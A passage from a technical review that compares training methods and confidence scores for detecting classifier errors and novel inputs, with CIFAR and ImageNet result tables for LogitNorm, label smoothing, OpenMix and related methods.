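| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.91 → 95.50 | 93.14 → 91.06 | 30.15 → 46.06 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.78 → 93.59 | 93.14 → 88.70 | 38.64 → 56.59 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 73.30 → 71.68 | 84.91 → 79.56 | 65.65 → 73.09 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.76 → 79.11 | 88.50 → 82.23 | 56.64 → 66.32 |
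| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.96 → 73.13 | 86.20 → 78.14 | 62.79 → 74.81 |

LogitNorm helped the CIFAR-10 networks detect novel inputs. It lowered FPR95 from 40.83% to 12.97% on the WideResNet and by 22 and 29 points on the other two networks. But outlier exposure had lowered it to 3.49% on the WideResNet. On the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, LogitNorm reduced AUROC for detecting errors by six points, while outlier exposure reduced it by only two, so error detection can clearly get worse even without training on outliers. LogitNorm does worse than outlier exposure on both tasks here, and its advantage is that it doesn't require collecting extra images.

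Accuracy also fell on all six networks, by up to 3.8 points, which contradicts Wei and colleagues' finding. Differences in network, training schedule or temperature could account for this. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, helps to show how much of the damage comes from extra errors and how much from worse ranking. It also reports the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the value that a perfect ranking would give at the same accuracy. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, LogitNorm raised the AURC (times 1,000) from 89 to 118 and the excess from 50 to 73, so the lower accuracy accounts for only about a fifth of the increase in AURC.

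The same tables contain the accuracies missing from the earlier comparison of outlier exposure. The networks trained with outlier exposure lost 0.4 to 0.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ResNet110 lost 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. But excess AURC on CIFAR-100 still rose by 14%, 27% and 30% on the three networks, so outlier exposure made the ranking worse there. On CIFAR-10, excess AURC hardly changed for the WideResNet (3.91 to 3.92), in line with the AUROC.

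With these accuracies we can redo the break-even calculation for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. LogitNorm lets through about 84 more errors per 10,000 known images but makes each novel image 28 percentage points less likely to get through. The benefit outweighs the extra errors once novel inputs make up about 3% of the total, compared with a little over 1% for outlier exposure. As before, this assumes that novel inputs are as easy to detect as those in the test.

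### Changing the score and leaving the network alone

Training with LogitNorm changes the network's weights, its accuracy and its confidence all at once. A cleaner comparison keeps the network fixed and changes only the score computed from its logits. Researchers have proposed many such scores for OOD detection, and Zhu and colleagues tested three of them on their ordinary networks:

- MaxLogit is the largest logit, without the softmax.
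- The energy score is log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)), with the sign chosen here so that higher means more confident.
- ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, often 1,000, before the softmax, and also shifts the input image slightly in the direction that raises the confidence.

The results for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet are below. The first four rows are the same network giving the same answers.

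| Training and score | Accuracy | Errors: AUROC | Novel inputs: AUROC | Novel inputs: FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, MSP | 95.91 | 93.14 | 92.32 | 40.83 |
| Ordinary, energy | 95.91 | 90.47 | 93.58 | 25.48 |
| Ordinary, MaxLogit | 95.91 | 90.60 | 93.14 | 26.72 |
| Ordinary, ODIN | 95.91 | 74.70 | 93.35 | 26.94 |
| LogitNorm, MSP | 95.50 | 91.06 | 97.47 | 12.97 |

Replacing the MSP with the energy score lowers AUROC on errors by 2.7 points, a slightly larger drop than training with LogitNorm caused. The replacement leaves the weights unchanged, so part of the conflict between detecting errors and detecting novel inputs comes from the score. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, where ResNet110 fell from 84.91 to 76.80 with the energy score and to 68.95 with ODIN.

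The energy score can be misleading about errors. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one image the logits 10, 9 and 0, and another the logits 5, 1 and 0. The first image strongly resembles two classes, and the classifier is close to undecided between them. Its MSP is 0.73 and the second image's is 0.98, but their energy scores are 10.3 and 5.0, which is the opposite order. The energy score is high when there is strong evidence for any class, which is a good sign that an image isn't novel. Whether the predicted class is right depends more on the gap between the two largest logits, which the energy score largely ignores.

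Zhu and colleagues make the same point more generally in their 2024 paper by working out the best possible rule for each task. To reject errors when a rejection costs c (and an accepted error costs 1), the best rule accepts an input x if the probability of its most likely class is at least 1 − c. To reject novel inputs, it accepts x if

p(x | ID) / p(x | novel) > (1 − π) / π

where π is the share of ID inputs and the two p's are the densities of ID and novel inputs at x. Take two classes on a line, each a bell curve of width 1, centred at −2 and 2. Errors pile up around 0, where both classes are equally likely, and the first rule rejects that region. An input at 8 is six standard deviations away from the nearest centre and is almost certainly novel. But the right-hand class is vastly more likely there than the left-hand one, so the first rule accepts it with near-total confidence. Around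 0 the two rules can agree, because ID inputs are also fairly rare there. This is one reason why the MSP is a decent baseline for both tasks.

The argument shows that a single score can't be ideal for both tasks. It doesn't imply that training for one task must harm the other, since a system could use two scores, as the DS-AURC allows. The argument also fits Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, in which the specialised OOD scores beat the softmax scores only on plainly novel images.

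Part of LogitNorm's damage may come from using the MSP as the score. Wei and colleagues report a calibration error of 67% for LogitNorm on CIFAR-10 before any rescaling. With an accuracy of 95%, this implies an average MSP of only about 28%. The logits are so small that the softmax is close to linear, and a linear softmax would rank inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the average one. The MSP then behaves much like MaxLogit, which also ranks errors badly on an ordinary network. If this is right, scaling up the logits before the softmax should recover some of the lost AUROC.

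### Label smoothing

Ordinary training gives the true class of an image a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Label smoothing mixes this target with a uniform one, using a strength α between 0 and 1:

target for class k = (1 − α) × [1 if k is the true class, otherwise 0] + α / K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities, which it does when the true logit is log(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5 above the others. A wider gap raises the loss, so label smoothing also limits how large the logits grow. It often improves accuracy, and many standard ImageNet training recipes include it.

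The smoothed loss is (1 − α) times the ordinary cross-entropy plus α times the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution. Lee and Cheon (2020) point out in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* that the second term is the outlier exposure penalty applied to ID images. That penalty is meant to reserve spread-out probabilities for outliers, so one would expect label smoothing to make ID images and outliers harder to tell apart. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and label smoothing worsened OOD detection at every strength, more so at higher strengths.

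Soft targets don't always make novel inputs harder to detect. Lee and Cheon also used only ID images to train a second network on the output probabilities of a network trained with outlier exposure. The second network detected novel inputs about as well as the first. On CIFAR-100 it also recovered the lost accuracy, reaching 76.8%, compared with 75.6% for the first network and 76.6% for ordinary training. So label smoothing seems to do harm because it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, whatever the image looks like.

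Label smoothing can therefore harm both novelty detection and error detection, rather than trading one off against the other. Its effect on error detection was the largest of any training method in Zhu and colleagues' 2024 tests on CIFAR-10. AUROC fell from 93.14 to 83.59 on the WideResNet, while accuracy stayed the same (95.91% and 95.92%). The other two networks lost about nine and ten points. On CIFAR-100 the losses were only 0.7 to 2.5 points. An earlier paper from the group, *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), reported a six-point drop on CIFAR-10 for a ConvMixer, a newer type of network.

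On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, label smoothing lowered the AUROC by almost 10 points and raised FPR95 by less than 5, whereas LogitNorm lowered the AUROC by only 2 points but raised FPR95 by 16. LogitNorm therefore seems to push some correct answers far down the confidence ranking, while label smoothing leaves some errors near the top, above a large share of the correct answers. This makes label smoothing worse for a user who accepts only the most confident predictions.

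### Why label smoothing damages the ranking

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied this on larger tasks. Selective classification means answering only when confident enough, and it depends on the same ranking as misclassification detection. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet from scratch, and a third network to label every pixel of street scenes, varying only α. Label smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the system accepted nearly all inputs, but did worse as the system became more selective. If the error rate among accepted ImageNet photographs had to stay at 1%, the smoothed networks could accept almost none.

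Xia and colleagues' explanation for this is that networks fit some inputs worse than others, and that label smoothing affects the badly fitted inputs differently. A network that learned the smoothed probabilities perfectly would be less confident about every input but would rank them exactly as before, because smoothing doesn't change the order of the targets.

Let q_k be the true probability that an image belongs to class k, and p_k the network's probability. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to logit k is p_k − q_k. With label smoothing it is p_k − (1 − α)q_k − α/K. The difference between them is

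α(q_k − 1/K)

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so label smoothing adds a downward push that grows with q_k. For the predicted class, q_k is the probability that the prediction is right, so the push on the largest logit is α(1 − P_error − 1/K), where P_error is the probability of an error. On ImageNet with α = 0.1, this push is 0.090 for a prediction with a 10% chance of being wrong and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. If the two predictions start with the same MSP, label smoothing therefore lowers the confidence of the first more, leaving the prediction that is more likely to be right with the lower confidence. A larger α makes this worse, as the experiments also found.

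Two of their measurements support the argument. Among test images with the same MSP, the smoothed network's maximum logits were larger for errors than for correct predictions, while the ordinary network's were about the same for both. They also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same thousand classes, which networks trained on photographs fit less well. They then accepted the 10% of images on which each ResNet-50 was most confident, about 9,090 images.

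| Training | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Most of the extra errors are sketches, as the explanation predicts. The vision transformer showed a milder version of the same pattern, with 125 errors after ordinary training and 548 at α = 0.3.

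The argument is less convincing for CIFAR-10. Real training labels are 0 or 1, so every correctly classified training image gets the same extra push, α(1 − 1/K). Networks end up classifying nearly all CIFAR-10 training images correctly, which leaves little room for uneven pushes, and yet Zhu and colleagues found the greatest damage there. The unevenness may come from earlier in training, or from how the network treats images it hasn't seen. (Zhu and colleagues blame the tight packing of classes in feature space, which they also hold against outlier exposure.)

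### Dividing by the norm after training

Xia and colleagues recommend a remedy with nearly the same name as LogitNorm, but it leaves training unchanged. At test time, it replaces the MSP with the largest logit divided by the length of the logit vector. Cattelan and Silva proposed this earlier and found that it helped many networks but not all. The length is a p-norm, (|f_1|^p + … + |f_K|^p)^(1/p), taken after subtracting the average logit, and p is chosen to give the lowest AURC on held-out images.

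Suppose one image has the logits 4, 3, −1, −3 and −3, and another has 1.89 for the first class and −0.47 for each of the other four. Both have an MSP of 0.73. With p = 2, the normalised score is 0.60 for the first image and 0.89 for the second. When two images have the same MSP, the one with the larger maximum logit tends to get the lower normalised score. In a network trained with label smoothing, that image is also more likely to be misclassified, so the normalised score corrects the ranking.

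In the experiments, the correction brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones, and the smoothed networks kept their lower error rate when accepting every input. Ordinary networks gained little, as the explanation predicts, because their maximum logits add little information about errors once the MSP is known. Xia and colleagues did not study novel inputs, where the correction might do harm. Networks trained with LogitNorm detect novel inputs by their shorter logit vectors, and dividing by the length removes that difference.

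### Calibration without better ranking

Zhu and colleagues' 2024 comparison of calibration methods included label smoothing. Another of the methods, the focal loss, gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. On CIFAR-100, it greatly improved calibration but not the detection of errors. The calibration error fell from 15.0% to 5.7% for ResNet110 and from 8.0% to 1.4% for the DenseNet, while the AUROC for detecting errors fell slightly, from 84.91 to 84.63 and from 86.20 to 86.07. A penalty on the size of the logits lowered the AUROC more, by one to six points across the six combinations of dataset and network.

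Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant after training, is the clearest example of how matching average confidence to accuracy needn't improve the ranking, as with the confidence penalty added to outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet110, scaling lowered the AUROC from 90.76 to 89.15 when the constant was chosen on held-out images. Choosing it on the test images, which a real user can't do, gave 90.88. Calibration and OOD methods showed the same pattern of harm on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50.

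### Typicalness-Aware Learning

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) accepts LogitNorm's diagnosis but argues that its fix is incomplete. With the length of the logit vector fixed, training can adjust only its direction, and for some images that direction shouldn't be pushed all the way to the label. The paper's example is a picture of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse". A classifier should be about equally confident in "horse" and "human", but training to match the label makes the network predict "horse" with 95% confidence.

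The method therefore varies the length of the vector from image to image, according to how typical each one is. It first trains the network for 5% of the schedule. From then on it keeps a queue with the mean and variance of the internal features of 20,000 correctly classified training images. For a new image, it computes the same two numbers and finds the distance d to the closest entry in the queue. Typicalness is then

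1 − (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances in the current training batch. An atypical image can then reach a low loss through a change in length, so training doesn't have to bend its direction as far towards a doubtful label. At test time the confidence score depends on the direction alone.

This measure of typicalness is crude. It reduces all the features to two numbers, and because it scales typicalness within each batch, every batch has one image with typicalness 0 and one with typicalness 1, however ordinary or strange its images are.

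The paper tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its broader setting counts novel inputs as failures, along with errors on ordinary and shifted images, but the system should still accept shifted images that the classifier gets right. The main claim is that the method improves AURC on CIFAR-100 by more than 5% over the flat-minima method by Zhu and colleagues, then the strongest competitor. That margin is modest for a measure that combines accuracy and ranking, and much smaller than the harm from LogitNorm, which raised AURC on CIFAR-100 by a third or more on every network.

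## OpenMix and the mixing of outliers with training images

Outlier exposure gives every outlier a uniform target, which usually reduces the classifier's ability to rank its own errors. Zhu and colleagues' OpenMix also trains on outliers, but it gives them their own output instead of a uniform target and blends each one with a training image before the network processes it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, OpenMix improved misclassification detection on all three networks they trained. It also improved OOD detection, though by much less than outlier exposure does.

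### The training procedure

OpenMix gives a classifier for K classes one extra output, the reject class. Each training step then runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled ID images and a batch of unlabelled outliers.
2. Draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 from the distribution Beta(10, 10).
3. Blend an ID image x with an outlier x′, pixel by pixel, into λx + (1 − λ)x′.
4. Blend the labels in the same proportion, with a weight of λ on the true class of x and 1 − λ on the reject class.
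5. Compute the cross-entropy on the unmixed ID images and on the mixed images, and adjust the weights to reduce

loss = average over ID images of −log p_y + γ × average over mixed images of [−λ log p_y − (1 − λ) log p_reject]

Zhu and colleagues set γ to 1 for the CIFAR datasets and to 0.5 for ImageNet. The network never trains on an unmixed outlier.

Beta(10, 10) is bell-shaped and centred on 0.5, with about 95% of draws between 0.29 and 0.71. Almost every mixed image therefore contains a substantial part of both pictures.

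For example, the earlier classifier of cats, dogs and horses might train on a blend of a dog photograph and an outlier photograph of a lorry, with λ = 0.6. A pixel with brightness 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the lorry picture gets 160 in the blend. The label vector, in the order cat, dog, horse, reject, is (0, 0.6, 0, 0.4). If the network outputs (0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3), the loss on this image is 0.90. The lowest possible loss is 0.67, which the network reaches when its output equals the label. Pushing the dog probability close to 1 would raise the loss on the blend, whereas it would lower the loss on the unmixed dog photograph.

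At test time, Zhu and colleagues predict the most probable of the K original classes and use its probability as the confidence. They don't mention rescaling the K probabilities to sum to one, which can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose the network gives one image the probabilities 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05 for the three animals and 0.45 for the reject class, and gives another image 0.30, 0.60, 0.08 and 0.02. Without rescaling, the confidences are 0.45 and 0.60. With rescaling they are 0.82 and 0.61, which reverses the order. A programmer who drops the reject logit before applying the softmax gets the rescaled version, perhaps without noticing. The unscaled version looks clearly better for detecting novel inputs, because a lorry ought to get a high reject probability, and rescaling removes its effect on the score.

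### The ablation

Zhu and colleagues ran an ablation, training networks with each component of the method on its own. One network used the reject class with unmixed outliers. Another used mixed images without a reject class and split the outlier's share of the label evenly among the known classes. Together with outlier exposure and OpenMix, these networks cover all four combinations of using or omitting mixing and the reject class. The figures are AUROCs for misclassification detection with a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gets 90.13.

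| | Uniform target | Reject class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmixed outliers | 90.02 (outlier exposure) | 91.15 |
| Mixed outliers | 87.13 | 92.09 (OpenMix) |

Mixing worsens the result by almost three points with the uniform target and improves it by almost one with the reject class. The same pattern holds for the three networks on both CIFAR datasets. The choice of label matters more than the mixing. The reject class beat the uniform target by 0.9 to 2.5 points when the outliers were unmixed and by 2.8 to 5.8 points when they were mixed.

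The reject class alone isn't a good method either, since it lowered accuracy on all six combinations of network and dataset and raised the AUROC on only four, by at most one point. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by about two points and the AURC got worse on every network. Adding mixing turned the loss of accuracy into a gain. ResNet110's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.30% after ordinary training, 71.44% with the reject class alone and 75.77% with OpenMix. Mixing mainly improved accuracy, but it also raised the AUROC by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

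The uniform target may do worse because it narrows the gap between the logits of the correct class and the other classes, which helps to separate clear images from doubtful ones at test time. In the example above, it would give the blend of dog and lorry a label of 0.73 for dog and 0.13 each for cat and horse, the same as label smoothing with a strength of 0.4. The loss is then lowest when the dog logit is only 1.7 above the cat logit, even though the image contains no cat. With the reject class, the targets for cat and horse stay at zero, and the remaining 0.4 goes to an output that can't be the predicted class. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that label smoothing alone harms error detection.

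The ablation doesn't include a network trained on blends of two ID images, so it can't show how much of the accuracy gain depends on outliers and how much would come from blending any two images.

### The label rule of MixOE

Two years earlier, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection with Mixup Outlier Exposure*, had mixed outliers with training images for a different purpose. Their method, MixOE, is meant to detect novel inputs that closely resemble the known classes, such as a new breed of dog shown to a classifier of dog breeds. Outlier exposure hardly helps detect such inputs. They blended dog photographs with scene photographs and found that both an ordinary network and one trained with outlier exposure often gave a confidence near 1 to images that were only 70% dog. Neither kind of training controls how quickly confidence falls between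 an ID image and an outlier.

MixOE sets that rate explicitly. It trains on ID images and on blends of them with outliers, and it labels each blend with λ times the true label plus 1 − λ times the uniform distribution. It has no reject class, so its labeling rule is the one that did worst in the ablation of OpenMix.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well MixOE detects novel inputs on five benchmarks, built from collections of birds, dogs, flowers, cars and aircraft. They kept about a hundred classes of each as ID and treated the rest as novel. They trained a ResNet-50 normally, then for ten more passes with outliers from a large web collection, after removing pictures related to the test classes. MixOE raised the area under the precision-recall curve on the novel classes by 3.6 to 6.1 points over the MSP and by 2.1 to 8.8 points over outlier exposure. Photographs of materials such as metal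 and leather worked about as well when used as outliers, so the outliers don't have to resemble the known classes.

Results were weaker when the ID classes had little in common. On two sets of fifty assorted ImageNet classes, MixOE scored 54.4 and 57.2, better than outlier exposure (51.1 and 49.7) but worse than energy-based training with outliers (63.0 and 67.6). Results also depended on which kinds of images the loss included. Zhang and colleagues tried adding unmixed outliers and blends of two ID images, and on the bird benchmark some of these combinations scored far below ordinary training (as low as 53.1, against 67.8).

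Zhang and colleagues tested MixOE on OOD detection but not on the ranking of errors. They found that it lowers confidence on ID images as well as on novel ones, on all five benchmarks. The ablation of OpenMix makes it likely that MixOE's label rule also hurts the ranking of errors. This evidence is indirect, since MixOE trains with outliers for only ten passes and its settings were tuned for novel inputs.

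### Detecting errors with OpenMix

The table compares ordinary training with OpenMix, using Zhu and colleagues' figures. Both columns of error detection use the MSP as the confidence score.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Errors: AUROC | Errors: FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.30 → 94.98 | 90.13 → 92.09 | 43.33 → 39.63 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.91 → 97.16 | 93.14 → 94.81 | 30.15 → 22.08 |
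| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.78 → 95.51 | 93.14 → 93.57 | 38.64 → 33.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 73.30 → 75.77 | 84.91 → 85.83 | 65.65 → 64.22 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.76 → 82.63 | 88.50 → 89.06 | 56.64 → 55.00 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.96 → 78.97 | 86.20 → 87.45 | 62.79 → 62.22 |

Every figure improves. The WideResNet on CIFAR-10 benefits the most, because it makes fewer errors and a smaller share of them go undetected. Its errors on the 10,000 test images fall from about 409 to 284, and its undetected errors fall from about 123 to 63.

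On CIFAR-100 the ranking improves much less. FPR95 falls by 0.6 to 1.6 points, which is about as much as it varies between training runs, and AUROC rises by 0.6 to 1.3 points. AURC falls from 89.1 to 73.8 for ResNet110, but about half of that drop comes from higher accuracy alone, which lowers the AURC of a perfect ranking from 39.3 to 32.1.

A variant of the method gives cleaner evidence on ranking. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pixel-by-pixel blend with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into the other. AUROC was still higher than with ordinary training on all six combinations, though only barely for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Accuracy, however, now rose on only three. ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 93.45, higher than with blending, while its accuracy fell to 93.73%. AURC improved on five of the six combinations.

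The OpenMix paper tests different mixing strengths by varying α in Beta(α, α) for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. When α is small, most draws of the mixing weight λ are close to 0 or 1, so most blends are nearly identical to either the outlier or the ID image.

| α | Accuracy | Errors: AUROC | Errors: FPR95 | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.30 | 90.13 | 43.33 | 9.52 |
| 0.1 | 92.76 | 92.04 | 46.69 | 9.30 |
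| 1 | 94.59 | 92.19 | 39.17 | 6.58 |
| 10 | 94.98 | 92.09 | 39.63 | 6.31 |
| 20 | 95.12 | 92.45 | 35.70 | 5.96 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that strong mixing works best because it produces low-confidence examples. The AUROC results hardly support this, since AUROC is about 92 at every strength. Stronger mixing mainly raises accuracy. FPR95 also improves, but it varies a lot between runs at the weak settings (the standard deviation at α = 0.1 is 5.7 points).

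The choice of outliers seems to matter less for OpenMix than for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues replaced their 300,000 natural images with CIFAR-100 images, Gaussian noise, noise with only two possible values, or computer-drawn blobs. Even noise gave some improvement, although natural images did better. In the original tests of outlier exposure, images distorted with noise didn't help at all. The difference makes sense if part of OpenMix's benefit comes from training on disturbed ID images, because the cause of the disturbance then wouldn't matter much.

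The OpenMix paper also reports better error detection on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 trained on random selections of 100, 200 and 500 classes, each with an equal number of other ImageNet classes as outliers. These outliers come from the same collection of photographs as the ID images, as they do in Kim and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, where outlier exposure did no visible harm. This is therefore a milder test of training with outliers than CIFAR.

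#### Corrupted images and rare classes

OpenMix helped most on corrupted images. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR images and tested them on copies distorted by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10, OpenMix raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 75.6% to 88.3% and its AUROC for detecting errors from 83.3 to 90.4, and lowered its FPR95 from 64.5% to 48.1%. At the FPR95 threshold, which accepts 95% of correct predictions, the share of corrupted images that were misclassified but still accepted fell from roughly 16% to 6%. Across the six combinations of network and dataset, accuracy rose by 5 to 13 points.

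OpenMix improves accuracy under covariate shift, whereas outlier exposure has been reported to reduce it by a large amount. OpenMix trains on blended images, such as a dog mixed with a lorry, and "dog" makes up a large part of the label. This helps the classifier learn to recognise a dog in a damaged picture.

Zhu and colleagues also compared OpenMix with CRL, an earlier method that trains the network to rank its training images by how often it has classified them correctly. On corrupted images, OpenMix did best on most measures, and they call it the best method, but CRL had a higher AUROC for ResNet110 on corrupted CIFAR-100 (79.0 compared with 78.6). In a separate test where some classes had far fewer training images than others, OpenMix had the highest AUROC and lowest FPR95 of the methods compared, though the figures for the other methods came from another paper that used the same set-up.

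### The claim to improve both tasks

Zhu and colleagues present OpenMix as a unified method for detecting errors and novel inputs. Their own results on novel inputs support this in comparison with a weak baseline. Each figure below is an average over six sets of novel images.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 FPR95, ResNet110 | CIFAR-10 FPR95, WideResNet | CIFAR-100 AUROC, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100 AUROC, WideResNet |
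| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, MSP | 51.69 | 40.83 | 74.21 | 77.96 |
| Ordinary, energy | 33.98 | 25.48 | 76.43 | 79.89 |
| OpenMix, MSP | 39.72 | 16.86 | 75.95 | 84.88 |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 5.28 | 3.49 | 86.33 | 90.07 |

OpenMix detects OOD inputs better than the MSP of an ordinary network in every comparison, but worse than outlier exposure. On ResNet110 it also does worse than the energy score, which needs no outliers or new training. The same researchers' flat-minima method, which uses no outliers either, reached an FPR95 of 39.50 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, practically the same as OpenMix. With this network, a user could therefore get OOD detection at least as good without the 300,000 extra images. The WideResNet results are much better, and the OpenMix paper doesn't explain why the networks differ so much.

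The choice between OpenMix and outlier exposure depends on how common novel inputs are, and we can estimate the break-even point as before. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, OpenMix lets through about 63 errors per 10,000 known images, while outlier exposure lets through about 180, assuming it lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. But each novel image is 13 percentage points more likely to get through with OpenMix. The break-even point is about 860 novel images per 10,000 known ones, so OpenMix is better when novel inputs make up less than about 8% of the total. For ResNet110, the break-even point is a little below 3%.

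These estimates again cover only far-OOD inputs. If novel inputs are mostly near-OOD, where outlier exposure often helps little, the case for OpenMix is stronger, even if OpenMix doesn't detect them either. MixOE's results suggest that mixing ID images with outliers could help detect near-OOD inputs, though MixOE labels the mixed images differently than OpenMix does.

The reject probability in OpenMix is also a potentially useful signal, because it directly estimates how much an image resembles an outlier. The test rule uses it only through its effect on the other probabilities. A system could use it as an OOD score with its own threshold, and rescale the other probabilities to rank errors. The DS-AURC of Li and colleagues is meant to evaluate two-score systems of this kind. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest combining OpenMix with the energy score, MaxLogit or ODIN. These scores made the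 ranking of errors worse on ordinary networks, so a user would need to add them as a second score and keep the MSP.

### The theorem

Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives the network few examples in the sparse regions between and around the classes, and that OpenMix fills these regions with uncertain examples. A theorem in their supplement is meant to justify this. In the theorem, which is one-dimensional, a class's images follow a bell curve f with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mixed images follow a curve f_mix with two bumps of the same width, centred on −1 and 1. The network trains on equal numbers of both, so the density of the training data is the average of f and f_mix. The theorem states that this average is higher than f wherever |x| > 1.5.

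The proof compares the two curves:

f_mix(x) / f(x) = e^(−1/2) × (e^x + e^(−x)) / 2

At the centre this ratio is 0.61, so adding the mixed images lowers the density there by about 20%. At x = 2 the ratio is 2.28, so the density rises by 64%. The ratio passes 1 at about x = 1.09, which is below the bound of 1.5, so the theorem is correct.

However, it assumes the shape of f_mix instead of deriving it from mixing. Suppose the outliers follow a bell curve of the same width as the class, centred on 10, and λ is exactly 0.5. The blends then follow a narrower curve centred on 5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. They land in a region that was nearly empty, but hardly any land at x = 2, where the density should increase according to the theorem, and the density there falls by about half. Getting blends centred on −1 and 1 would take outliers centred on −2 and 2, which overlap heavily with the class.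 This contradicts the paper's description of the outliers as lying farther away. The calculation also assumes that mixing happens in the space where the classes form bell curves. OpenMix blends pixels, and a network doesn't generally map the midpoint of two images to the midpoint of their features.

Even a corrected theorem would not show where the errors are. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, centred on −2 and 2, the errors lie mostly around 0, which is a sparse region, as the argument requires. But the density is just as low at 3.6, on the outer side of the right-hand class, where only about one prediction in two million is wrong. Adding training density there does not help error detection. And if the centres are less than two standard deviations apart, the density is highest halfway between them, where the classifier is most often wrong. With this much overlap, even the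 best possible classifier has an error rate of at least about 16%. The CIFAR-100 networks here have error rates of 17% to 27%, although two classes on a line are only a loose guide to a hundred classes in many dimensions.

Zhu and colleagues' evidence for where errors fall in feature space is a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions. In the plot for OpenMix, most misclassified images lie in sparse areas. But t-SNE tends to even out differences in density, so it is a poor tool for judging whether errors lie in sparse areas. The experiments are much better evidence for OpenMix than the theorem, and the ablation doesn't depend on the theorem.

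### Later work

All the OpenMix results above come from the group that developed it. Later papers, such as the review *Open-world machine learning* (2024), have mostly cited it for the finding that outlier exposure harms error detection, and these citations are not independent replications.

Lei, Ji and Liu (2024) criticise the uniform target for a different reason in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They found that networks trained only on ID images tend to give an outlier clearly higher logits for some known classes than for others. They take this to mean that outliers contain weak versions of known features, as a lorry has wheels like a car's. The uniform target forces the logits of all classes to the same level, whether or not the outlier contains features of those classes. Their method, MVOL, evens out only the logits of the classes whose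 features the outlier contains, and leaves the others lower.

The criticism partly applies to OpenMix as well. If cars are one of the training classes, OpenMix still assigns a lorry's whole share of the label to the reject class, even though the lorry has wheels like a car's. That may be harmless, since the reject class is a reasonable choice for a lorry and the label doesn't raise the logits of unrelated classes. MVOL detects novel inputs with MaxLogit, which ranked errors worse than the MSP on ordinary networks, so success at OOD detection wouldn't by itself make MVOL better at detecting errors.

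More recent work on error detection has tried to avoid retraining. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, start from a finished classifier and the MSP, which they still treat as the standard baseline. They note that feature-based scores built for OOD detection are consistently worse than the MSP at finding errors. Their method, CANARY, adds a second signal to the MSP. It stores the features of correctly classified training images and removes the 512 directions in which these vary most, because the MSP already reflects most of that information. For a new image, it measures the distance from the remaining features to their 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class. It then combines this distance with the MSP using a single weight chosen on held-out ID images.

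CANARY matched or improved on the MSP's excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests on shifted ImageNet data across five networks. Its gains are small when the MSP already ranks well. On two versions of the same vision transformer, it raised AUROC by 0.42 points where the MSP was weaker and 0.08 where it was stronger. OpenMix's gains on CIFAR don't follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10 they were 1.7 points for the WideResNet and 0.4 for the DenseNet, although both started from an AUROC of 93.14. Those networks are small and were trained from scratch, so the CIFAR results give little idea of how much OpenMix would help a large pretrained network, where there is less left to gain.

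## Training for flat minima

Outlier exposure and OpenMix both need a collection of outside images. Zhu and colleagues also developed FMFP ("flat minima for failure prediction"), which uses only the labelled training images and changes how training updates the weights. In their tests, it improved the ranking of errors on all three CIFAR networks. It also improved OOD detection on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it made novel inputs harder to detect on two of the three networks.

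### Reliable overfitting

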